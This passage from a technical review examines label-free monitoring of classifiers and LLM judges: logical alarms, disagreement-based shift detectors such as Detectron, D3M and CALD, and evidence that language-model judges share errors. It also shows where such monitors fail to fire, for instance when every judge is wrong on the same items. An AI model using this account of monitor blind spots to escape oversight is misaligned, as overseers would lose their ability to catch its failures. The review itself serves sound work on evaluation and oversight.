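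*Logical Alarms for Misaligned Classifiers*, in the documentation for Corrada-Emmanuel's NTQR software, gives an example with ten items. One classifier labels 2 items positive and 8 negative, and the other labels 8 positive and 2 negative. If 3 items are truly positive, the second classifier can correctly label at most 2 of the 7 negatives. If 6 are positive, the first can correctly label at most 2 of them. At least one classifier must miss the 50% requirement for every possible number of positives, from 0 to 10, which triggers the alarm. If the second classifier had labelled only 3 items positive, there would be no alarm, because both classifiers could meet the requirement if 3 or fewer items were truly positive.

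There is a shortcut that follows from the same constraints. To get a share x of a class right, a classifier must use that label for at least x times as many items as the class contains. This applies to whichever classifier uses the label less. Adding up over all the classes gives

x ≤ (the sum, over the labels, of the smaller of the two classifiers' totals) / (number of items)

The limit for the first pair is (2 + 2)/10 = 40%, so any requirement above that sets off the alarm. The limit for the second pair is (2 + 7)/10 = 90%.

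The shortcut also shows that the limit can miss disagreement. Two classifiers that each label half the items positive have a limit of 100%, even if they disagree on every item. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges this and describes a stronger version that uses the votes on each item, but his demonstrations use only the totals. An operator can make up for much of this weakness with the error-sum bound, which in this case proves that at least one of the classifiers is at most 50% accurate.

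### Language models as graders

Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, tried the alarm on three language models that checked another model's solutions to 281 arithmetic problems. The true labels, which the alarm did not use, show how well each one did:

| Grader | Called incorrect | Called correct | Wrong solutions caught | Right solutions accepted |
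|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 146 | 135 | 57% | 77% |
| Mistral Large | 27 | 254 | 11% | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 47 | 89% | 48% |

For Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo, the limit is (27 + 47)/281, or 26%. This set off the alarm for a 50% requirement, which both models had failed. But for Claude Haiku and Mistral Large, the limit is 58%, so there was no alarm, although Mistral Large missed almost nine in ten wrong solutions. A bad classifier can therefore go undetected even when its partner meets the requirement.

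The second demonstration, in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025), uses MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges compare two chatbots' answers and pick the better one or declare a tie. The two graders, GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's authors, judged the same 25 comparisons. According to a majority of other human experts, model A was better in 4, model B was better in 14, and 7 were ties.

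| Grader | Chose A, B, tie | Right when A was better | Right when B was better | Right on ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's authors | 5, 10, 10 | 25% | 64% | 57% |
| GPT-4 | 4, 18, 3 | 50% | 86% | 14% |

With 25 items and three labels there are 351 possible class mixes. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that none of them allows both graders to exceed 50% on every label, and his other 2025 paper puts the threshold even lower, at 46%. Both figures are wrong. The limit from the totals is (4 + 10 + 3)/25 = 68%, and the following answer key fits the votes on each item:

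| Authors' choice | GPT-4's choice | Comparisons | Possible correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3 | A |
| A | B | 2 | A |
| Tie | A | 1 | A |
| B | B | 10 | B |
| Tie | B | 6 | B for five, tie for one |
| Tie | Tie | 3 | Tie |

Under this key, the authors are right about 5 of 6 As, 10 of 15 Bs and all 4 ties. GPT-4 is right about 4 of 6 As, all 15 Bs and 3 of 4 ties. Every score is at least two-thirds, so the disagreements justify an alarm only if the requirement is above two-thirds. Both graders actually failed the 50% requirement, but their disagreements don't prove it.

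Some knowledge of the class mix would have been enough. GPT-4 declared only three ties, so an operator who knew that at least six comparisons were ties could have concluded that GPT-4 was right about at most half of the ties. NTQR lets the operator restrict the alarm to a plausible range of class mixes. But in a changing stream, a range based on old data may no longer be correct and can cause false alarms.

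### From one segment to the next

Corrada-Emmanuel's demonstrations each use a single set of items, so applying the alarm to a series of segments is an untested inference from the method. The logic carries over because each segment has its own answer key. Accuracy and class mix can both change between segments, whereas Hui and Walter's method requires accuracy to stay constant.

Classifiers 1 and 2 from the earlier example have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 and independent errors, so they agree on 74% of items. When classifier 1's accuracy falls to 0.7, they agree on 62%. The highest possible accuracy of the worse classifier therefore drops from 87% to 81%. If the operator requires both to be at least 85% accurate, the alarm first goes off in the later segment.

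That alarm proves that at least one classifier is now below 85%, but it doesn't prove that either got worse. Classifier 2 was already at 80% in the reference period, when there was no alarm, so a new alarm can reveal a problem that existed earlier.

To prove a change, the operator needs labelled accuracies from the reference period. Here the error rates were 0.1 and 0.2, for a total of 0.30. In the later segment the classifiers disagree on 38% of items, so the total must be at least 0.38:

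rise in total error ≥ D in the new segment − (e₁ + e₂ in the reference period)

The classifiers' total error has risen by at least 8 percentage points, which proves that at least one of them has lost at least 4 points of accuracy, even if their errors are correlated. But classifier 1 lost 20 points. The bound misses the other 12 points of total error because the classifiers are now both wrong on the same 6% of items, and each of those items counts as two errors. With a third classifier, the triplet formula would recover the full 20 points if the classifiers' errors were independent. If the reference accuracies come from a labelled sample, the operator should also subtract a margin for sampling error before claiming any change.

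The bound can't show which classifier failed, since it concerns only their total. A third classifier narrows the possibilities. If classifier 1 sets off the alarm with each of the other two, either classifier 1 has failed or both of the others have. Trusting the majority adds an assumption that the logic was meant to avoid.

A better next step is to label the items on which the classifiers disagree. In a later segment of 1,000 items, there are about 380 of these. Labels would show that classifier 1 was wrong on about 240 of them and classifier 2 on about 140. Classifier 1 is therefore at most 76% accurate, which proves that its accuracy fell from 90%. Classifier 2 is at most 86% accurate, which is consistent with no change. The labels also give the exact difference between the two accuracies, because shared errors lower both equally.

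Other measures of performance may need more labels. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (2026) finds that labels for every item on which the classifiers disagree are not always enough to show which has the better F1 score, a combination of precision and sensitivity. That score also depends on which of the items they agree on are true positives.

### What "no false positives" covers

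Corrada-Emmanuel writes that the alarms work "with no false positives". This is correct for the items observed if the calculation is right and the items have correct answers. The MT-Bench error shows that the calculation needs checking. He calls the verification of his software "patchy" in NTQR's documentation.

Some questions may also have no correct answer. On MT-Bench, for example, human experts agreed on about 80% of judgments. If two experts disagree on a fifth of the comparisons, they can't both be right on more than 90% of them, even if every comparison has a right answer. As Corrada-Emmanuel points out, an alarm proves only that no answer key would let all the graders pass.

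An alarm also proves nothing about items outside the segment. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues state that an operator cannot use their logic to infer past or future values of the same statistics. Suppose that two classifiers each have a stable long-run accuracy of 90% and make independent errors. They will disagree on five or more items in about 48% of segments of 25 items. Each time, at least one of them has made three or more errors, which proves that its accuracy on that segment was 88% or less. An operator who retrains a model after every such proof will mostly be reacting to chance. To draw a conclusion about the classifier itself, the operator has to treat the segment as a sample and allow for random variation, which goes beyond pure logic.

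### When classifiers are wrong together

The alarm's main limitation is that it can't detect errors that all the classifiers share. In the arithmetic test, all three models accepted the same 15 wrong solutions, and counting disagreements could not reveal these errors. The alarm can miss a concept change for the same reason.

Corrada-Emmanuel accepts this limitation and compares the alarms to smoke detectors, which are useful although they can't diagnose a fire. He and his colleagues recommend using enough classifiers that a few are more likely to fail than all at once. This recommendation reintroduces a weaker form of the independence assumption, which may be too optimistic for language models because they can share errors.

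Shared errors do less harm to the logical alarm than to the triplet formula, which can give an estimate of perfect accuracy for identical copies of a mediocre classifier. The alarm doesn't go off for such copies, which misleads the operator only if they take the absence of an alarm as evidence of good performance. When an alarm does go off, its proof holds however strongly the errors are linked.

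This makes the logical alarm good as a backstop for serious failures but poor at catching declines of a few points. The error-sum bound takes almost no computation, so an operator who already runs two classifiers can add it to a more sensitive agreement alarm. The sensitive alarm would prompt someone to check recent items, and the bound would show when at least one classifier had definitely missed the requirement on those items.

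## The view that models must be made to disagree

The logical alarm allows for every possible answer key, so its operator learns nothing from complete agreement. Most of those keys are absurd, and an operator with labelled data from a reference period can rule many of them out by asking how far a classifier that does as well as the deployed one on the labelled data could disagree with it on the new segment.

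Suppose that every spam email in the reference period mentioned a lottery and contained a link, and no legitimate email did either. A filter that flags links and a filter that flags mentions of a lottery would both be perfect on this data. The next month, half of the emails contain a link but don't mention a lottery. Two filters trained in the ordinary way may both have learned to flag links, so they agree on every email, and an alarm triggered by a fall in agreement doesn't go off. A monitor that deliberately searches for a filter that fits the old labels but disagrees on the new emails would find the lottery filter. This shows that the old labels don't determine how to classify half of the new emails.

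The true labels also follow some rule that fits the old data. If that rule is among the classifiers in the search, the deployed classifier's error rate on the new segment can't exceed its maximum disagreement with any of them. A low maximum is therefore reassuring, as long as there has been no concept change. A high maximum is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the classifier could be wrong. In the example, the link filter may still be right about every email.

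### Detectron

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a test called Detectron. It works as follows:

1. Take a small batch of N new items, say 50, and record the deployed classifier's labels for them.
2. Train a second classifier of the same type on the original training data and the new batch together. Reward it for correct labels on the training data and for contradicting the deployed classifier on the batch. With two classes, this just means flipping the batch's labels.
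3. Give each contradiction a weight of 1/(N + 1). Contradicting all 50 labels is then worth 50/51, slightly less than one correct training label, so fitting the old data always comes first.
4. Stop training early if performance on separate familiar data falls more than 5% below the deployed classifier's.
5. Set aside the items that the second classifier has contradicted, and train another on the rest. Continue up to a total of five. The batch's disagreement rate is the share of items that at least one of them contradicted.
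6. Do the same with 100 batches of familiar items that played no part in training. Raise an alarm if the new batch's rate is above the 95th percentile of these 100 rates.

Step 6 is necessary because a flexible classifier can learn to disagree with the original classifier on almost any small batch by memorising it. When Ginsberg and colleagues trained their classifiers for too long, they disagreed with the original on nearly every example in both familiar and unfamiliar batches, so the amount of disagreement no longer distinguished the two.

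A second version of the test averages the class probabilities of the deployed classifier and the classifiers trained to disagree with it, then compares how uncertain these averages are on new and familiar items. This version is usually more sensitive, but its result is harder to interpret than the share of items on which the classifiers disagree.

Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on three known changes in data. In the first, a classifier trained to diagnose heart disease from patient records in Cleveland and Hungary received records from Switzerland and Long Beach. The second went from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of similar photographs, and the third, Camelyon17, went from some hospitals' tissue slides to another's. They also tested ordinary ensembles, whose members trained separately with no reward for disagreeing. With batches of 50 items and a false-alarm rate of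 5%, disagreement within the ordinary ensembles revealed the change in 32% of the heart batches, 74% of the photograph batches and 13% of the slide batches. Detectron's rates were 82%, 83% and 96%, respectively. This is good evidence that forcing disagreement helps, although the heart comparison is not quite fair, because Detectron used decision trees there and the ensemble used neural networks.

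The results on the photographs also gave some evidence that the contradictions are linked to accuracy. As Ginsberg and colleagues removed the items that their contrary classifiers had contradicted, accuracy on the remaining items rose, so the early contradictions tended to fall on mistakes. But accuracy dropped in all three changes, so the tests can't show whether Detectron avoids raising an alarm after a harmless change.

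### An upper limit on the error rate

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, used a contrary classifier, which they call a critic, to calculate how high the error rate could be. For a deployed classifier f and another classifier h, the *disagreement discrepancy* is

Δ(f, h) = (share of new items on which f and h disagree) − (share of old items on which they disagree)

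If h gives the true labels, these shares are f's error rates. So

error on new data = error on old data + Δ(f, truth)

The operator doesn't know the true labels of the new items, but can train a critic to make the discrepancy as large as possible. The key assumption is that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the truth. With n_old and n_new items, the following then holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

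error on new data ≤ error on old data + Δ(f, critic) + √((n_old + 4n_new) × ln(1/δ) / (2 × n_old × n_new))

For example, suppose a classifier misclassifies 10% of 10,000 old items, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of the old items and 12% of 1,000 new ones. The discrepancy is 0.10 and, with δ = 0.01, the last term is 0.057, so the error rate on the new data is at most about 26%.

The assumption is plausible because the critic is trained to disagree with the classifier, whereas the true labels are not chosen for that purpose. But the critic is only a linear function of the deployed network's features. If the network represents old and new items similarly, no such critic can treat them very differently, no matter how many of the new ones the network gets wrong. Domain-adversarial training causes this problem because it trains a network to represent old and new data in the same way. The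 assumption also fails under concept change.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image benchmarks. For networks without domain-adversarial training, the results were:

| Method | Average gap between predicted and true error | Cases where true error was no higher than predicted |
|---|---|---|
| ATC, an estimate from the network's confidence | 0.067 | 30% |
| Critic using the network's final scores | 0.150 | 99% |
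| The same, without the last term | 0.083 | 76% |
| Critic using the network's internal features | 0.281 | 100% |

With domain-adversarial training, the critic that used the final scores was right in only 75% of cases. For monitoring, the bound is most useful for clearing a classifier. If the bound is below the error rate the operator can accept, the classifier is probably safe, but many good classifiers will fail this test because the bound is loose.

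One reason the bounds are loose is that old and new data overlap. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, pointed out that the critic's training rewards it for agreeing with the classifier about an old item and for disagreeing about a new one that looks just like it. This matters for monitoring because successive months of a stream usually overlap heavily. Mishra and Liu train another model to tell old items from new ones, and reduce the reward for disagreeing about items that look old. This gave tighter bounds that remained reliable. The method assumes that the classifier does no worse on the familiar-looking part of the new data than it did before.

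A more serious flaw affects problems with more than two classes. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that minimizing the training losses of both Detectron and Rosenfeld and Garg can fail to find the largest possible disagreement, even with unlimited data. Detectron's loss pushes the contrary classifier to spread its probability evenly over all the other classes. Suppose there are five classes, and a kind of item has 0.6 times as much weight in the old data as in the new batch, so the contrary classifier should disagree about it. The loss is lowest when the original label has a probability of 0.375 and each of the other four has about 0.156, so the contrary classifier still predicts the original label.

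Marchant and colleagues' replacement loss penalises only the probability of the original label. With two classes, it is equivalent to the old loss. They tried it in Detectron on the heart records, with five levels of severity instead of a yes-or-no diagnosis. The AUROC for telling changed batches from familiar ones rose from 0.82 to 0.91 with 10 items and from 0.91 to 0.98 with 20. They also found that, when δ was small, the error bound failed more often than δ allows, whichever loss they used.

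### D3M

Detectron requires the original training data and several rounds of training for every new batch. The repeated training is slow, and privacy rules may prevent a hospital from keeping patient records alongside a deployed model. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, removed both requirements with a method called D3M, which samples predictions that disagree with the deployed model's instead of training new classifiers to disagree with it.

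The deployed network needs a special last layer. For each item, this layer gives every class's score a normal distribution, with a mean and a spread, instead of the single number an ordinary network gives. The training loss falls as the network fits the labels better and rises as its distributions move away from a standard starting distribution. The network's official label for an item is the class with the highest average probability.

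Before release, the operator builds a set of reference values from familiar items, which need no labels:

1. Draw a batch of m items at random from held-out data, with replacement.
2. Record the network's official label for each item.
3. For each item, draw 5,000 sets of class scores from the last layer's distributions. Divide the scores by a setting called the temperature, convert them to probabilities, and draw a label at random using those probabilities.
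4. This gives 5,000 complete sets of labels for the batch. Calculate how often each set disagrees with the official labels, and keep the highest rate.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until there are 1,000 of these maximum disagreement rates.

After release, the operator applies steps 2 to 4 to each new batch of m items. D3M raises an alarm if the batch's maximum disagreement rate is at or above the 90th percentile of the 1,000 reference values. On familiar data, this should happen about 10% of the time.

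D3M's sampling is a much cruder search than Detectron's training. The published procedure draws each item's labels independently of the other items, so a set of labels might not match the output of any single classifier, let alone one that fits the old data. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the network gives its chosen label a probability of 90% on each item in a batch of 50. A set of random labels will then disagree with the network on 5 items on average, and the set that disagrees most out of 5,000 will differ on about 14. If the probability is 80%, these numbers rise to 10 and 21. So D3M in effect measures the network's uncertainty, and it will miss mistakes that the network makes with high confidence.

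### What the guarantees assume

Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantees for an ideal version of D3M. This version searches every classifier in the model family whose error rate on the old data is below a set limit, rather than a sample of them, and picks the one that disagrees most. The proofs assume two classes, independent items, no concept change, and a model family that contains the true labelling rule.

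In the proofs, a change is "deteriorating" if some candidate disagrees with the deployed classifier more often on the new data than on the old. When accuracy falls, such a candidate must exist, because the true labelling rule is one. The converse is false in general, because the deployed classifier can be right about every new item while another candidate is wrong about many of them. An operator therefore cannot conclude from an alarm alone that accuracy has fallen.

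The paper gives a condition under which the converse is supposed to hold, but no deteriorating change can meet it. The condition requires the candidate's disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the limit on error in the old data and κ is the limit on the total variation distance between the old and new data. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Disagreement between the two classifiers is such an event, so its probability can rise by at most κ. The theory therefore never shows that an alarm means lost accuracy.

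A related limitation is that the guarantee against false alarms doesn't cover harmless changes that let the candidates disagree more. With enough training data, the false alarm rate is guaranteed to stay close to the chosen level, but only if no candidate disagrees more on the new data.

Detection is guaranteed only if the maximum disagreement is higher on the new data than on the old. This condition can fail even when accuracy drops. If the deployed classifier has an error rate of 10%, a candidate with the same error rate can disagree with it on up to 20% of the old items. Every candidate may disagree with it less often than that on the new items. In that case, the detection rate stays near the false-alarm rate, however many items arrive. Nguyen and colleagues propose using a more accurate classifier, which reduces the possible disagreement on the old data.

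### Detection rates in small batches

The table shows how often each method detected the three changes from Ginsberg and colleagues' tests.

| Data | Method | 10 items | 20 items | 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Detectron, disagreement | 0.24 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.05 | 0.82 ± 0.04 |
| Heart disease | Detectron, uncertainty | 0.45 ± 0.05 | 0.88 ± 0.03 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Heart disease | D3M | 0.38 ± 0.19 | 0.25 ± 0.28 | 0.69 ± 0.33 |
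| CIFAR-10.1 | Detectron, disagreement | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.54 ± 0.05 | 0.83 ± 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | Detectron, uncertainty | 0.35 ± 0.05 | 0.56 ± 0.05 | 0.92 ± 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | D3M | 0.40 ± 0.10 | 0.45 ± 0.10 | 0.74 ± 0.12 |
| Camelyon17 | Detectron, disagreement | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.96 ± 0.02 |
| Camelyon17 | Detectron, uncertainty | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | D3M | 0.89 ± 0.20 | 0.93 ± 0.05 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |

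Nguyen and colleagues describe the two methods' performance as similar, but they compared D3M only with Detectron's disagreement version. Detectron's uncertainty version outperformed D3M in every test except CIFAR-10.1 with 10 items. D3M was also allowed a false-alarm rate of 10%, compared with 5% for Detectron, which made its task easier.

Detectron's spreads are standard errors over 100 test batches, while D3M's are standard deviations over ten complete rounds of training and calibration. On the heart records, D3M's detection rate of 0.69 has a standard deviation of 0.33, so one hospital's copy might catch nearly every changed batch while another's misses most of them. D3M does much better with larger batches, and with 200 items it detected at least 99% of the changes on all three data sets.

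Even these figures are probably optimistic. The team chose D3M's settings partly by how well the method detected the changed data, which an operator wouldn't have in advance. They also discarded any run with a false-alarm rate of 10% or more on unseen data of the familiar kind, and kept going until ten runs passed. An operator could apply this check before release.

### Hospital records

The most realistic test used the records of more than 200,000 patients in general internal medicine at seven hospitals. Nguyen and colleagues identify the data as GEMINI on their project page. The task was to predict death within 14 days, and each batch had 200 patients.

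To test change over time, the team trained a model on admissions up to mid-2017 and tested it on each half-year from 2018 to 2021. The share of patients who died varied between 2.95% and 4.50%, but the model's performance barely fell. D3M raised few alarms, while methods that compare the distributions of old and new inputs raised many.

To test a harmful change, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, and gradually mixed in patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. As the share of older patients grew, performance fell, and D3M and all the other methods raised more alarms.

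An operator would want this pattern, but a monitor that is less sensitive to every change would also produce it, because replacing young adults with people over 85 is a much bigger change than the passage of six months. A better test would include a large harmless change and a small harmful one. The half-years also contained no real decline in accuracy, so they show that D3M can avoid false alarms over time, but not that it would detect a gradual decline.

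D3M also does not specify what should happen after an alarm, a gap that *Label-Free Detection* criticises in several recent detectors. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that hospitals log the alarms for review by a committee, which could then order an audit or retraining.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), a successor by some of the same researchers, comes closer to separating how harmful a shift is from how large it is. It introduces CALD, a method for tabular foundation models, which classify rows of a table by reading labelled rows alongside them, without training on the task. CALD briefly adjusts the final part of the model, rewarding it for correctly labelling a fixed set of familiar items with known labels, called the anchor, and for contradicting its own earlier labels on the new batch. These two aims conflict if the new items are familiar, so the model does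 worse on the anchor, but they hardly interfere if the new items are unfamiliar. CALD therefore raises the alarm when the model does unusually well on the anchor.

On 14 data sets, CALD matched or beat 15 other detectors on harmful changes and had the best trade-off on harmless ones. Its signal grew with the harm a change did, not with the size of the change, and the hospital test lacked this evidence. However, the team used data known to have changed to help choose the learning rate for each main test, so their guarantee on false alarms doesn't cover those results. Their proof that CALD detects changes applies only to extreme ones, and the condition the proof requires failed on all ten benchmarks where they checked it.

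### Streams and decision trees

Sá Neves, Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles*, tried forced disagreement on continuous streams. They split each incoming batch into an earlier and a later part, and made two copies of an ensemble of 100 classifiers. They trained one copy on the earlier part and the other on the later part, using labels the ensemble itself had assigned, flipped differently for different members. They then measured how often each pair of members disagreed within each copy. The method signalled drift if a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found a difference between the two sets of rates.

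They compared ensembles of neural networks with ensembles of streaming decision trees, which grow as items arrive. Each artificial stream had 90,000 items and five changes. The table gives the average delay, in items, in detecting abrupt changes in six of the streams, with the number of false alarms in brackets. ADWIN monitored true errors, and IBDD monitored only the inputs.

| Stream | Neural networks | Streaming trees | ADWIN | IBDD |
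|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF2 | 910 (4) | 2,840 (12) | 1,533 (5) | 60 (147) |
| SEA0 | 365 (1) | 2,025 (0) | 320 (2) | 86 (113) |
| SEA1 | 980 (0) | 1,775 (6) | 1,680 (0) | 57 (100) |
| SEA2 | 1,620 (1) | 2,275 (5) | 1,750 (2) | 61 (90) |
| Hyp0 | 685 (1) | 1,400 (17) | 190 (6) | 64 (108) |
| Hyp1 | 490 (0) | 2,000 (18) | 360 (3) | 64 (108) |

Over these six streams, the neural networks took an average of 842 items to detect a change and raised 7 false alarms in total, while the trees took 2,053 items and raised 58. When the changes were gradual, the delays were closer, at 1,648 items for the networks and 2,250 for the trees, but the trees still raised three times as many false alarms.

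Sá Neves and colleagues blame the trees' rigidity. A neural network adjusts its parameters a little with every item, so flipped labels soon affect its answers. A streaming tree learns mainly by adding branches, which it does only after collecting enough evidence, and it rarely undoes an old split. Its disagreement therefore reflects its history more than the new data. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by making the trees more flexible. It also doesn't apply to all trees, since Detectron worked well on the heart records with trees trained from scratch for each batch.

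Despite the paper's title, the set-up used labels in several places. The ensembles trained more heavily on each item when their current error rate was high, and calculating that rate requires true labels. The evaluation followed the usual practice for streams, in which a classifier predicts each item's label and then learns from the correct one. The team also tuned the detectors' settings using scores that depend on knowing when the changes happened. As with Mahdi and colleagues' detector, the short delays therefore do not show how the method would perform on a fully unlabelled stream. An operator who receives labels this quickly can monitor the error rate directly.

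## Whether classifiers fail independently

The triplet formula, the eight-pattern solution and Hui and Walter's two-segment method all assume that classifiers make independent errors within each class. Without labels, agreement on a wrong answer looks the same as agreement on a right one, so these methods need independence to work out how common shared mistakes are. Agreement alarms and logical alarms don't depend on independence to be correct when they go off, but shared errors can prevent them from going off. The methods that train models to disagree don't assume independence, but they do require assumptions about which other classifiers fit the old data.

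### When all three classifiers fail together

Suppose the three classifiers with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and independent errors are given a segment in which 20% of the items are of a new kind, such as spam from a campaign in an unfamiliar style. All three classifiers get every one of these items wrong and perform as before on the other 80%.

The classifiers agree on all the new items, so each agreement rate becomes 0.8 times its old value plus 0.2. The rates rise from 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62 to about 0.79, 0.73 and 0.70. The triplet formula then gives these accuracies:

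| Classifier | True accuracy before | True accuracy after | Formula's estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

Classifier 1 has lost 18 points of accuracy, but the operator sees a gain of 1 point. The agreement rates would have been the same if all three classifiers had got every new item right. Their accuracies would then have been 0.92, 0.84 and 0.76, all within 2 points of the formula's estimates.

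Using all eight vote patterns doesn't help. If all the new items and half of the other items are spam, spam now makes up 60% of the segment, and classifier 1 catches 60% of it. The eight-pattern solution estimates that spam makes up 44% of the segment and that classifier 1 catches 85% of it. All of its estimates for the three classifiers are possible values, so the operator gets no warning.

An alarm for falling agreement does not go off, because agreement has risen. The logical alarm also becomes harder to trigger. Classifiers 1 and 2 now disagree on 21% of items instead of 26%, so the worse of the two could be up to 90% accurate, compared with 87% before. An operator who also investigates rises in agreement would notice a change of 5 to 8 points, but agreement also rises when items get easier. A monitor that trains a model to disagree has a better chance of detecting the problem, since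 the old labels may not determine how to classify the new campaign.

Classifiers usually share only some of their errors. Let ρ be the correlation between two classifiers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated across the whole stream and 1 if they fall on exactly the same items. With error rates e₁ and e₂, the quantity that the triplet formula uses becomes

C₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1) + 4ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

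The formula assumes that the second term is zero. How far it is from zero in practice depends on the classifiers.

### How often classifiers share errors

In Corrada-Emmanuel's search for independent trios of classifiers, no test had exactly independent errors. The conditions favoured independence, because he gave each classifier its own features and training items and discarded trios whose results made no sense. He defined the correlation between two classifiers on one class as the share of that class's items that both get right, minus the product of the shares that each gets right. For example, if two filters catch 90% and 80% of spam, and both catch the same 75%, the correlation is 0.75 − 0.72 = 0.03.

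That is a very strict standard, since chance alone produces small correlations in a finite sample. A bigger concern is that his check for sensible results was a poor guide to accuracy. He selected one evaluation from each of his three data sets, and the trio for the Adult income records gave the least accurate estimates, although more trios had passed the check on Adult than on the Mushroom data.

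Training classifiers on separate data does not by itself make their errors independent. Jiang and colleagues trained image networks on separate photographs, and the networks disagreed on about 35% of the test images. If their errors had been independent, they would have disagreed on at least about 45%.

Language models share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 items from each of three language-inference data sets, where the task is to judge how two statements relate or which hypothesis best explains an observation. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. On the main data set, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. For k judges with average correlation ρ, the number of independent votes that would carry as much information is

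k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

which here is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when independence would predict fewer than one. They were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those.

Some of these items are ambiguous, so the human majority is not always a clear standard. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Kohli also tried Dawid and Skene's procedure, which assumes independent errors. Its labels were less accurate than a simple majority vote on the main data set (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly more accurate on the two-class data set (89.5% against 88.7%).

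The average correlation on that two-class data set was 0.33. If every pair in the example trio had this correlation, the triplet formula would estimate accuracies of 0.91, 0.89 and 0.81 instead of the true 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The estimate for the best classifier would be nearly right, but the other two would be 9 and 11 points too high.

More recent models share errors too. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from finance exams and company reports. They asked each question in several forms, for example with the answer options reordered or with irrelevant text added. On the 4,264 items that both models answered, they shared 282 mistakes, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent. In 159 of the 282, each model gave its wrong answer consistently across variants. The items come from at most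 800 distinct questions, so the evidence is weaker than the item count suggests, but the excess of shared mistakes is still large.

With three or more classifiers, pairwise correlations don't determine how often all of them fail on the same item. Suppose three classifiers each have an error rate of 20% and no pair is correlated. If their errors are fully independent, all three are wrong on 0.8% of items, but the same pairwise figures allow anything from 0% to 4%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general result and measures the effect on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 language models failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so a few mistakes in the answer key could account for much of the difference.

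Two earlier studies found that better models make more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used three sets of results:

| Data | Models | Items per model | Similarity of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 multiple-choice questions | Same wrong answer 42% of the time when both are wrong (12.7% by chance) |
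| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 multiple-choice questions | Same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong (33% by chance) |
| Job applications | 20 | 1,800 pairs of a CV and a job description | Differences from human ratings were strongly correlated |

Models from the same developer made more similar errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models. The percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. The chance figures assume that all wrong answers are equally likely, which is rarely true. The result matters most for monitoring with more than two classes, because two classifiers can then both be wrong about an item and still disagree.

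Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy more directly. For two-class labels, their measure reduces to

(observed agreement − agreement expected from independent errors) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the shared-failure example, the similarity between classifiers 1 and 2 rises from 0 to 0.53. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Replacing a classifier with a more accurate one may therefore make its errors more similar to those of the other classifiers.

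### Remedies and their costs

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured the effects of training classifiers on separate data. They trained pairs of probes, which are simple linear classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to tell true claims from false ones. When the two probes in each pair were trained on separate halves of the data, the correlation between their errors fell by 0.043 for one type of probe and did not fall for the other. For the first type, the better probe's error rate rose from 18.6% to 21.0% because it had half as much data. The share of false claims that both probes classified as true did not change.

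Mixing developers helped a little more. With one type of probe, pairs of models from the same family had an average error correlation of 0.36, and pairs from different families had 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with the other type it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. For two classifiers with error rates e₁ and e₂, the share of items that both get wrong is

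e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

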